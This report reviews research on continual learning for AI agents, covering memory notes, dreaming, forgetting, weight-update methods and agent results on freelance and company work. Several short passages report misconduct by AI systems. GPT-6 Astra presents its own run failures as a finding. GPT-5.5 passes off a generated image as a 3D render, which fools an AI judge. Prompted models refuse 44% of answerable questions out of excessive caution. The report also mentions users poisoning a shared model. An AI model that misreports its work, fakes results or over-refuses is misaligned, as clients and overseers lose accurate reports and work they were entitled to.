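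*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) looked more closely at what agents store. Each of its puzzles has a rule for turning one colored grid into another. An agent uses one point for each worked example it requests and each wrong answer it gives. Failing uses the full budget of 16 points, so an agent that succeeds after two examples and one wrong answer uses 3/16 of its budget. Each of the 25 puzzles comes back seven times with a new grid, so the agent can't reuse an old answer, but if it has kept the rule it can solve the puzzle without using any points.

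Afterwards, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and test the agent on new grids for the same 25 puzzles. The table shows what share of its spending the agent saved with each kind of memory, compared with the same system with its memory wiped. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and GLM-5.3 Flash is a stronger one.

| What carried over | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | −1% | 25% |
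| Copies of examples it had paid for | 37% | 44% |
| Notes written under expert instructions | 3% | 74% |
| An automatic library of tested programs | 65% | 81% |

Both agents would have done better with a simple file of old examples than with the notes they chose to write. GLM recorded a rule for every puzzle, but its harness loaded only six notes at the start of a session, before the next puzzle was known, so the model saw the right rule just 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned.

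GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had similar trouble in three different harnesses. One kept a note for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, and the agent never did. Another loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that saved nothing. The third never moved anything into lasting memory. When the researchers told Luna to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, store it and reuse it, the savings were between 62% and 72% in all three harnesses. Luna could evidently use a good memory but didn't work out on its own what to store. More powerful models may be better at this, as the recent Earthborne Rangers results suggest.

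Memory can make an agent perform worse. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares task sequences designed so that earlier solutions can be reused with ordinary sequences, where they may not be reusable. On the ordinary sequences, memory often helped little and sometimes lowered scores. On one ordinary sequence, Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* lists a success rate of 64.4% for a standard agent and about 59% for two memory designs. One of the two designs scored 67.8% in a second setting, so the harm is not consistent.

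### Dreaming

In May 2026, Anthropic announced "dreaming", a feature that tries to improve an agent's notes between sessions. It is meant to help agents find recurring mistakes and decide which memories to keep, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Anthropic's documentation describes it as a background job that takes an existing store of notes and transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. The model checks the notes, removes duplicates, reorganizes them and adds patterns it finds in the transcripts. The developer can tell it what to look for, such as preferences about coding style. The job saves the result in a separate store and doesn't change the model's weights.

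Dreaming should help with the contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes that the auditors found in the Earthborne Rangers notes. It would help less with GLM's problem in *Continual-ARC*, where the note was correct but the harness failed to load it.

In *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, a talk on Anthropic's memory products, the speaker says that one customer's agents made 90% fewer mistakes on their first pass after the customer gave them memory. The figure is the customer's own and covers memory in general, so it does not show how much dreaming adds. Measuring that would require running the same agent on new tasks twice, once with its notes from before a dream and once with its notes from after.

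### The same models, two opposite results

In July 2026, Epoch found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't improve over repeated games of Earthborne Rangers, but ByteDance found that both models improved for 12 hours on *EdgeBench*. Both findings are probably right, because the agents practised under very different conditions.

An *EdgeBench* agent keeps its work, so each attempt can start from the best version so far. It also gets frequent and specific feedback. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, and the judge scored the parts separately. The scores showed that its figures for the speed and separation of the source were the weakest part, so the agent worked on those and raised their score from 64.2 to 89.0 with 17 submissions in about an hour. Over the whole run, only 27 of its 224 submissions made a noticeable improvement,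 but it could keep each one. In Earthborne Rangers, the board resets after every playthrough and only the agent's memory of it survives. A poor result after hours of play also doesn't show which of the agent's many choices caused it.

This suggests that agents are good at improving one piece of work under steady feedback but much worse at carrying lessons over to the next. The most direct test is *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its whole session and files from problem to problem, while the other started afresh every time. The table shows how many points the first version gained over the second, on a 100-point scale. Search efficiency is the average of the best score so far over the 30 minutes, so it rewards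 finding good solutions early.

| Model | Search efficiency | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The agents with experience led by 24 points on average after a quarter of the time, but by 1.2 points at the deadline. A run scores zero until it produces a valid solution, and experienced agents produced one sooner (nine minutes sooner in Kimi K3's case), so much of the early lead was a head start. Once Qin and colleagues allowed for the timing and quality of the first solution, none of the agents searched better with experience than without it. Experience is still valuable when time is short, and a company that pays by the hour might care more about the head start than the final score.

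Qin and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the lessons. On one sequence, about forecasting for energy systems, they started every session afresh and let agents carry over only written cards describing what they had learned. Some agents got cards from an unrelated sequence instead. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the irrelevant cards improved final results about as much as the relevant ones, so the content of the lessons can't explain the improvement. Some very specific cards made Sonnet's results worse by leading it to stick with a weaker type of model.

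*Continual-ARC* also supports the distinction. After the test on familiar puzzles, its agents faced 100 puzzles they had never seen. All the rules came from the same library of 160 basic operations, so agents could have reused any operations they had identified. None of the note-taking methods saved a measurable amount, even where expert instructions had saved 74% on the familiar puzzles. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example of a lesson going wrong. An agent won the first level of a game on the theory that it could push the boxes, then lost the second by relying on the same theory.

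In other studies, though, memory and experience generally helped. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of harness and memory across ten models in a test that runs over many sessions. For every model, every combination with memory beat the same harness without it. *ContinualSkillBench* finds that working through linked tasks in order generally helps, though the size of the benefit varies widely. In Qin and colleagues' artificial problems, the tasks in each sequence shared the same underlying data. For four of the five agents, experience gave a larger advantage on every later task than on the first, so these agents were carrying something useful to new tasks.

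The Earthborne Rangers results also fit the distinction poorly. The agents played the same game every time, so they never had to transfer a lesson to a new task, yet July's models still failed to improve. Opus 5.5 later did improve under similar conditions, with only its notes and summaries carrying over from one game to the next.

What the agent has to carry over therefore seems to matter more than whether the next task is new. A fact about a database or a procedure from an earlier session fits in a sentence, and today's agents can use it if the harness shows it to them. It is harder to write down how to manage fatigue over a long game, or how to work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle. This is close to Patel's argument that text can't convey most of what practice teaches, but Opus 5.5's progress suggests that better models can record more of it in notes than he expected.

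Lenton and colleagues also tried putting the lessons into Qwen's weights by training it to imitate GLM's moves. This saved 29% on the unseen puzzles, where notes had saved nothing. Some of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness, since Qwen had previously solved fewer unseen puzzles with it (18 out of 100) than without it (31). But the trained version solved about 50, so it must have learned something about the puzzles as well. However, it learned this from a stronger model that had expert instructions, not from its own experience.

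## Methods that let the weights keep learning

Lenton and colleagues trained a small model's weights so that it solved unfamiliar puzzles more cheaply, after notes had failed to help. In principle, a company could similarly train a released model every night on the day's work. The main obstacle is that training a model on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier.

### Why new training damages old skills

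A model that multiplies its input by a single weight, w, is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Task A is to double a number, and task B is to multiply it by five. For an input of 1, the squared error is (w − 2)² on task A and (w − 5)² on task B. Training on A moves w to 2. Training on B then moves it to 5, and the error on A rises from 0 to 9 because training on B minimizes only the error on B.

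A developer can add a penalty for moving w away from its old value, and minimize

(w − 5)² + λ(w − 2)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best weight is then (5 + 2λ)/(1 + λ).

| λ | w | Error on old task | Error on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.56 | 5.06 |

A weak penalty lets the model learn the new task but makes it worse at the old one, and a strong penalty does the opposite. With only one weight, the model can't get both tasks right at any value of λ.

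Real networks have billions of weights, so some setting often works for both tasks, but ordinary training may miss it. Suppose the toy model has a second weight, v, which it adds to w only on task B. Setting w to 2 and v to 3 solves both tasks. But if training on B starts from w = 2 and v = 0, it moves both weights equally, because they affect the error equally. It stops at w = 3.5 and v = 1.5, which solves task B but leaves an error of 2.25 on task A. Freezing w and training only v would have solved both.

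IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the usual remedies into three groups, and the toy model has a version of each. Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones, which in the toy model would lead training to w = 2 and v = 3. Regularization is the penalty, and its best-known form, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, applies the penalty mainly to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The third group adds capacity, as v does. One popular method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, in which developers freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

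### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting by teaching small models twenty invented facts one after another, with each lesson starting from the weights left by the previous one. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They then asked questions that had not appeared in training, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

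After training that repeated each fact in the same two formats, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. Training with 24 varied examples per fact raised this to 46%. In a further experiment, using varied examples for later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 38 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. This may be partly because repeating one sentence changes the weights more than training on varied examples does.

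Even the better method lowered the model's score on 100 general questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, from 81.0% to 62.3%. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, the model scored about 46% when it relied on its weights. The same model scored 77% when the researchers put the relevant fact in the prompt.

### Models that write their own lessons

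In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write the varied examples itself, using a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of things the passage implies. The system trains a copy of the model on that list, then tests the copy with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. It rewards the model for the self-edits that produced the best copies, so the model gets better at writing its own training material.

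Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on its first self-edits raised this to 39.7%, and two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%, slightly better than training on material from the much larger GPT-4.1.

Each trial of a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because the system had to train and test a model. A round of 250 trials would take two to three hours if run one after another. SEAL also does nothing to prevent forgetting, and accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually as the edits accumulated. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each edit for forgetting and can reject it or scale it down.

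### From Titans to Hope

Google Research has concentrated on network design. Its Titans architecture, first published in December 2024, puts a small memory network beside the main model. The main model's weights stay fixed, while the memory network updates its own as it processes input, in response to anything it did not predict.

Test-time training is a related idea. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) proposes that a model keep training on next-token prediction as it reads a long text. This compresses the text into the weights, so the computation per token stays constant instead of growing with the length of the text. Developers include the same procedure in the model's original training to prepare it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a similar signal to write what the model reads into "fast weights", which affect how it processes later tokens.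 These changes usually apply only to the current input, so they are closer to a more efficient context window than to learning on the job.

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes forms of memory between temporary and permanent. In a standard model, the context changes with every token, while the weights never change after training. Google's Hope architecture, which contains Titans modules, adds a chain of blocks that update at rates between these two extremes. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. The slower blocks change rarely, so what they learn should last longer.

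Google's early language tests of Hope used models with 340 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* shows that the largest averaged about 58 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 57 for Titans and 52 for a standard design. Those benchmarks test language and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about lasting memory. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results did not solve forgetting but suggested that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it.

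### How the sleep framework works

Hope's blocks have a fixed capacity, so new knowledge must eventually overwrite something. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add a scheduled offline phase to deal with this. The paper came out in June, and the company publicized the method in October in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. The cycle has six steps:

1. While "awake", the model takes in new material and holds it in its context window and its faster blocks.
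2. When a fast block is due for an update that might overwrite what it holds, the model stops taking input. The system calculates the block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
3. The system opens a new expert in the next, slower block. An expert is a part of the network that a component called a router uses only for some inputs.
4. The model as it was before the update becomes the teacher, and the updated model with the new expert becomes the student. Training adjusts only the new expert until the student's predictions are close to the teacher's. A second exercise rewards the student for continuing the teacher's texts in the way the teacher did.
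5. The system applies the update and clears the temporary experts out of the fast block, so that it can use their capacity again.
6. The model then "dreams", which means generating its own training examples. The router brings in an extra expert at random, to mix in unrelated knowledge. A filter scores each example by how training on it would change the weights, keeps the highest-scoring ones and adds a few at random for variety. As in SEAL, the system then trains copies of the model on the survivors and rewards the examples that led to better results.

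The fourth step repeats, on a larger scale, the trick of freezing w and training v. The new experts are small because they are "low-rank". In a network 4,096 units wide, a full matrix of connections has 16.8 million weights. Two thin matrices that pass the signal through 64 units, the size Behrouz and colleagues used, together have about half a million.

Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that Google's post describes a fixed architecture and training rules that people define, although some online accounts described a model that makes itself smarter. For practical reasons, Behrouz and colleagues suggest building the spare experts in from the start and leaving them dormant, so a model that kept learning for years might run out of them.

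### What sleep improved

Behrouz and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the most relevant test, they taught the models to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their original training, one after the other. Models that relied on in-context learning did well on each language separately but lost most of the benefit when they learned both. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one language. Hope with three consolidation stages almost matched its single-language results, and each additional stage improved retention. Search Engine Journal reports that Google describes the loss as near zero. However, two languages are a short sequence, and O'Neill and colleagues caused serious damage with only twenty facts.

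On BABILong, a benchmark that asks questions about facts scattered through very long texts, Hope stayed almost perfect up to 10 million tokens. Titans did about as well up to about one million tokens, then got much worse. GPT-4 failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but that comparison is old and also unfair, because the small models had trained for this benchmark and GPT-4 had not. Without that training, Hope's score also dropped substantially.

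For facts, the researchers repeated the SEAL test, in which a model answers questions about passages it can no longer see:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming, the part that builds on SEAL. The full framework beat SEAL by only two or three points. On a set of eight visual puzzles with five attempts each, it led by 80% to 72.5%, a difference of only three attempts out of 40.

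The framework raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.6% for the best rival training method. The competition has 30 problems, so the lead is less than one problem on average. On the 2025 competition, the score rose only from 68.1% to 69.0%. Leaving out the new experts lowered the score by about one point on each of the three mathematics tests. These results show that the method trains a model decently, but they don't show the model learning from use.

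Sleep uses four times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of training steps. But Behrouz and colleagues report that fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as sleep to reach the same mathematics scores.

### Invented news from the 2030s

It is hard to test whether a model has learned a new fact if the fact might already be in its training data. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* by inventing events from 2030 to 2035, including a typhoon, a British election and a complete football World Cup. Their training method, Synapse, has a larger model write news articles about the events, along with questions and pairs of good and bad answers. The bad answers are outdated, made up or needlessly evasive. Half of the question-and-answer training uses general material, to limit forgetting.

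After learning 542 facts with Synapse, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.7% of questions correctly, while the original model averaged 63.3% with methods that put facts in its prompt. Two other small models also did better with Synapse. Its advantage was largest on questions about an event's likely consequences.

On simple questions about a single fact, models with the facts in their prompts still did better than Synapse, getting 91% right. Synapse scored lower mostly because it got exact numbers wrong, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Giving the Synapse model ten retrieved facts as well corrected these errors, and it then ranked first or second on every type of question.

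The advantage of updating the weights on questions about the facts' consequences may not carry over to leading models. Models given the facts in their prompts declined to answer 44% of those questions, so part of their disadvantage came from excessive caution. A stronger model would probably refuse less often and reason better from the same facts. Zheng and colleagues also inserted all the facts in one batch. They did not test repeated updates, the condition under which O'Neill and colleagues found the worst forgetting.

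### Notes or weights

| | Notes | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a fact | One sentence, in seconds | Thousands of tokens of training, in minutes |
| Using it | The model reads it again each time | No extra reading |
| Best suited to | Exact facts, preferences, procedures | Skills and implications |
| Inspecting it | Read the file | Test the model's behavior |
| Undoing it | Edit or delete a line | Restore old weights or remove an adapter |

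Synapse needed 18 hours to write the material for its 542 facts and eight hours to train on it with two high-end chips, or about three minutes and 6,900 tokens per fact. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so a harness could load a 50-token note about 400 times before using as much computation as the training alone. Weight updates therefore make more sense for knowledge that a model uses constantly than for one customer's filing system. They also seem better suited to skills, as Lenton and colleagues' puzzle results suggest.

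Notes are much easier to check than weights. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had written in its notes that a building stood on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west side, so every time it left the building, it assumed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran its "dreaming" process, which compared the notes with the full log and corrected the error. With the corrected note, Claude reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. Google also uses the word "dreaming", but its process changes the weights, where nobody could find and correct a single wrong sentence this way.

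A weight update can also change answers that should stay the same. When Zheng and colleagues taught 100 deliberately false facts to Llama, its accuracy on related questions whose answers should not have changed fell from 54% to 10%. Adding examples of what should stay the same brought it back to 52%.

Forgetting a fact is also not the same as deleting it. O'Neill and colleagues studied facts that a model could no longer answer any questions about. Typically, 69% of the increase in the fact's log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a statement of it) remained. This does not prove that anyone could recover the fact, but a company that had to erase a customer's data could not rely on later training to do it. Restoring an earlier copy of the weights would work, but it would also remove everything the model had learned since. Removing an adapter is cleaner, provided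 that the developer trained a separate one for each customer or project.

### Why released models still don't do this

No leading lab is known to offer a model whose weights change automatically as an individual uses it. The closest thing is probably Google's Vertex AI, a platform where businesses can train LoRA adapters for Gemini models, but they have to run that training deliberately, and it doesn't happen during a conversation. Google hasn't announced plans to put the sleep framework into a product.

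An adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so storage isn't the main obstacle. According to Goodhart, companies rely on fixed weights so they can trust that a model that worked yesterday will work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for each user, which would make it harder to test and secure. Transformer adds that if every user's feedback changed a shared model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

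Companies may also expect longer context windows to make weight updates unnecessary, a view Patel sets out in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

### A new ingredient or more compute?

SEAL and Synapse look mostly like another way to use more compute. Both rely on ordinary fine-tuning and improve the results by using extra compute to write better training material. A supporter of broad scaling could easily accept them, but would have to concede that a model whose weights never change is not enough.

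The sleep framework is more plausibly a new method of learning, because it changes where new knowledge is stored and protects the old weights during the transfer. Test results on how much this matters are mixed. On facts, 13 of the 17 points gained came from dreaming, which mostly consists of generating and filtering more data. On the two languages, where the difficulty was retaining the first while learning the second, extra consolidation stages clearly helped. So the new design seems to help more with retaining knowledge than with acquiring it. The experiments only cover models up to 8 billion parameters, and none compares months of these updates with using the same compute for a stronger model that keeps good notes.

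## How agents perform in real work

A year ago, AI agents did badly at work that people pay for. The Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, is the best public record of how much has changed since. Today's agents have fixed weights, so they should still do badly at this work if agents have to keep learning after release to be useful.

### 240 freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on freelance projects and found that the best agent could automate 2.5% of them. The 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each includes a brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would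 accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
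| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

The figures down to Fable 5 are from Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, which developed the test together. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5's score at 16.1%, but the two organizations now list 15.8%. The last four scores are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's score for Fable 5.1 is close to the human evaluators' score for Fable 5, which suggests that the two sets of scores are roughly comparable.

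Part of the rise came from better harnesses. In 2025 each agent had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and $50 to spend, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had this help too, so Fable 5's lead over them probably comes mostly from the model.

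Fable 5 may not have been cheaper than hiring freelancers, who charged $633 on average. If it used its full $150 budget on every project and clients accepted 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, each would cost about $360.

The projects are self-contained, so 41.3% is roughly how much of this work an agent can do without learning on the job. The test leaves out projects that require direct contact with a client or long-term evaluation, where memory would matter most. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected higher scores on this and two similar tests to go with greater usefulness in practice, but warned that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

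The Center for AI Safety also found that agents don't fail more often on projects that take people longer, and that their success rate rises slightly with length. METR's time horizons rely on success falling as tasks get longer, which does hold for software. If agents failed at freelance work mainly because they lost track of what they were doing, they should have done worse on the long projects. This is decent evidence that memory within a project is not the main problem, although a project that takes a person 30 hours may take an agent only a few minutes.

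### Epoch AI's own jobs

In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand his own tasks to the agents available in February 2026, and they failed all of them. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

The larger test in October used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart report that each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, and got about the same context as a new hire. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

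In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

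In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others. Again, none met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 had more than doubled its predecessor's score on the freelance projects.

Epoch's results look a little worse than they should because the test leaves out chart-making. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped the task and now partly automates it in daily work.

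A more important limitation is that Epoch gave the agents the context a new hire would have, then judged their only attempt by the standard it sets for employees. Many people would fall short of that standard on their first day, then get comments and do better the next month. A single attempt can't show whether an agent would also improve.

### Why agents fail

An agent has to find out where things are and what matters to the company, which an experienced employee already knows. GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes this difficult. According to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), it has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and finance, and 14 specialist partners helped to make them. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about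 2,000 files. When the test came out at the start of November, the best model completed 12% of the work and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

Memory of earlier jobs would solve only part of this. An agent that had worked on ten other deals might know which files to open first, but the facts about the snack company would still be new to it. Agents also miss context that is available to them. ShellBench, a test of personal errands, gives agents a collection of emails, calendars, chats and receipts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that in 79.5% of attempts at one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school.

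Other failures come from poor judgment. In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although it had all the evidence it needed to catch the mistake. A note to check the token budget would prevent this mistake next time, but it might not help with a different flaw in an experiment.

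Epoch also asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style. It produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Amodei expects a model to learn Patel's taste from this kind of material, but Fable 5.1 didn't pick up Epoch's style. This is only one chart, but it supports Patel's view that examples alone don't always convey taste.

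Weak perception and clumsy use of software explain some of the freelance failures. The July agents still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which are quick jobs for a skilled person. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models did, but gave it crude, rounded prongs. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was untextured and malformed.

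AI judges have similar weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It would have had to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes to notice that the bathroom picture was fake, and agents are still bad at using 3D software.

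Some failures are more mundane. Scale Labs counted what went wrong with the agents of 2025:

| Problem | Share of failed projects |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Missing or unfinished parts | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or wrong files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some projects failed in several ways. Inconsistency, the problem that looks most like forgetting, was the least common. However, these problems are symptoms rather than causes, and their shares have probably changed as the models improved.

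Agents are also unreliable. ShellBench ran each task three times under identical conditions, and even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. Some of the variation between results comes from the harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in one harness and 38.1% in another. The choice of model generally mattered more, but the harness made a bigger difference for more powerful models than for weaker ones, an issue the ARC-AGI-3 results had left open.

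A lack of memory between tasks explains few of these failures, but tests made of single tasks would rarely reveal it.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies use agents continuously and publish some results. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. That figure is an average over very different kinds of work. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

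Researchers chose which tasks to hand over to agents, so the 46% doesn't apply to research as a whole. It may also understate the improvement, because researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents get better, which would lower the success rate.

Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. The example of the AI judge of freelance work is a reason to trust the trend in these ratings more than the level, though judging who led a piece of work may be easier than judging a 3D model. Even if the true share in August were half the estimate, it would still have risen greatly in six months.

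*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) presents early evidence from InnovationEval, a separate Epoch AI test, that AI can't yet automate this research. The companies' figures are consistent with that. Anthropic estimates that people still lead about three quarters of the work, and OpenAI's researchers still have to handle the 54% of tasks that their agents don't finish.

### Who remembers and who learns

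These results may mean that agents can take over a good deal of work without continual learning. Even with fixed weights, they now complete two fifths of the freelance projects and lead perhaps a quarter of one company's research. They can also work for much longer than a single session. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which one engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated over 1,000 copies and helpers for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. The code it had already written could provide much of its memory.

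The other reading is that agents manage without memory because people supply it. A client worked out what she wanted and wrote the brief. Epoch's staff decided which 11 tasks were worth doing and collected the context. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and have to remember what went wrong last time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and more hours, so clients are evidently still paying people to work with AI.

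The developers also do much of the learning. OpenAI released several new models between March and October, and they probably account for most of the rise from 23% to 46%. Improvement from one model to the next is weak evidence about whether an agent gets better at a job it is already doing.

Both readings fit the evidence, but they apply to different amounts of work. Agents with fixed weights can clearly take over many separate tasks, so those tasks don't require continual learning. It is still unclear whether these agents can take over a whole job, which includes deciding what to do next and not repeating mistakes from the month before.

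### What would settle it

The missing data would show how performance changes with time in the same job. The table compares two agents that never learn with a hypothetical new employee who needs ten corrections in her first week and 10% fewer each week after that.

| | First week | Week 22 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employee | 10 | 1.1 | 100 |
| Agent as good as she was at the start | 10 | 10 | 520 |
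| Much better agent | 1 | 1 | 52 |

The weaker agent looks as good as the human employee in a one-week trial, but needs five times as many corrections over the year. The stronger agent needs half as many as she does, without learning anything. So better models can make up for not learning if they start out good enough, but they have to start out better the longer people stay in a job.

A company could test whether agents need to learn on the job by giving a person and two copies of an agent the same work for six months. One copy would keep its notes, and the other would lose them every week. The company would have to use the same model throughout, because improvement from a new release could be mistaken for learning. It would count the corrections that the person and each copy needed, and how often they repeated a mistake after being corrected. If both copies needed as few corrections as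 the person by the end, learning on the job would be unnecessary for that work. If only the copy with notes did, notes would be enough. If the person needed fewer corrections than either copy, the critics would have good evidence that agents need something that text can't provide.

OpenAI and Anthropic could use their own records to estimate roughly how much an agent's notes help it, by comparing success rates on projects where the agent has been collecting notes for a day, a month or half a year. They would need to match the tasks for difficulty, because people may save the harder ones for an agent that already knows the project.

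## What experts and forecasters expect

No company has published a six-month comparison like that, so people have to judge from incomplete evidence. Several groups have asked experts what they expect, and some well-known researchers and commentators have given dates for when advanced AI will arrive.

### Whether scaling is enough

In the best-known survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 people (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered a question about whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. About two thirds of the sample were academics and just over half were North American, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

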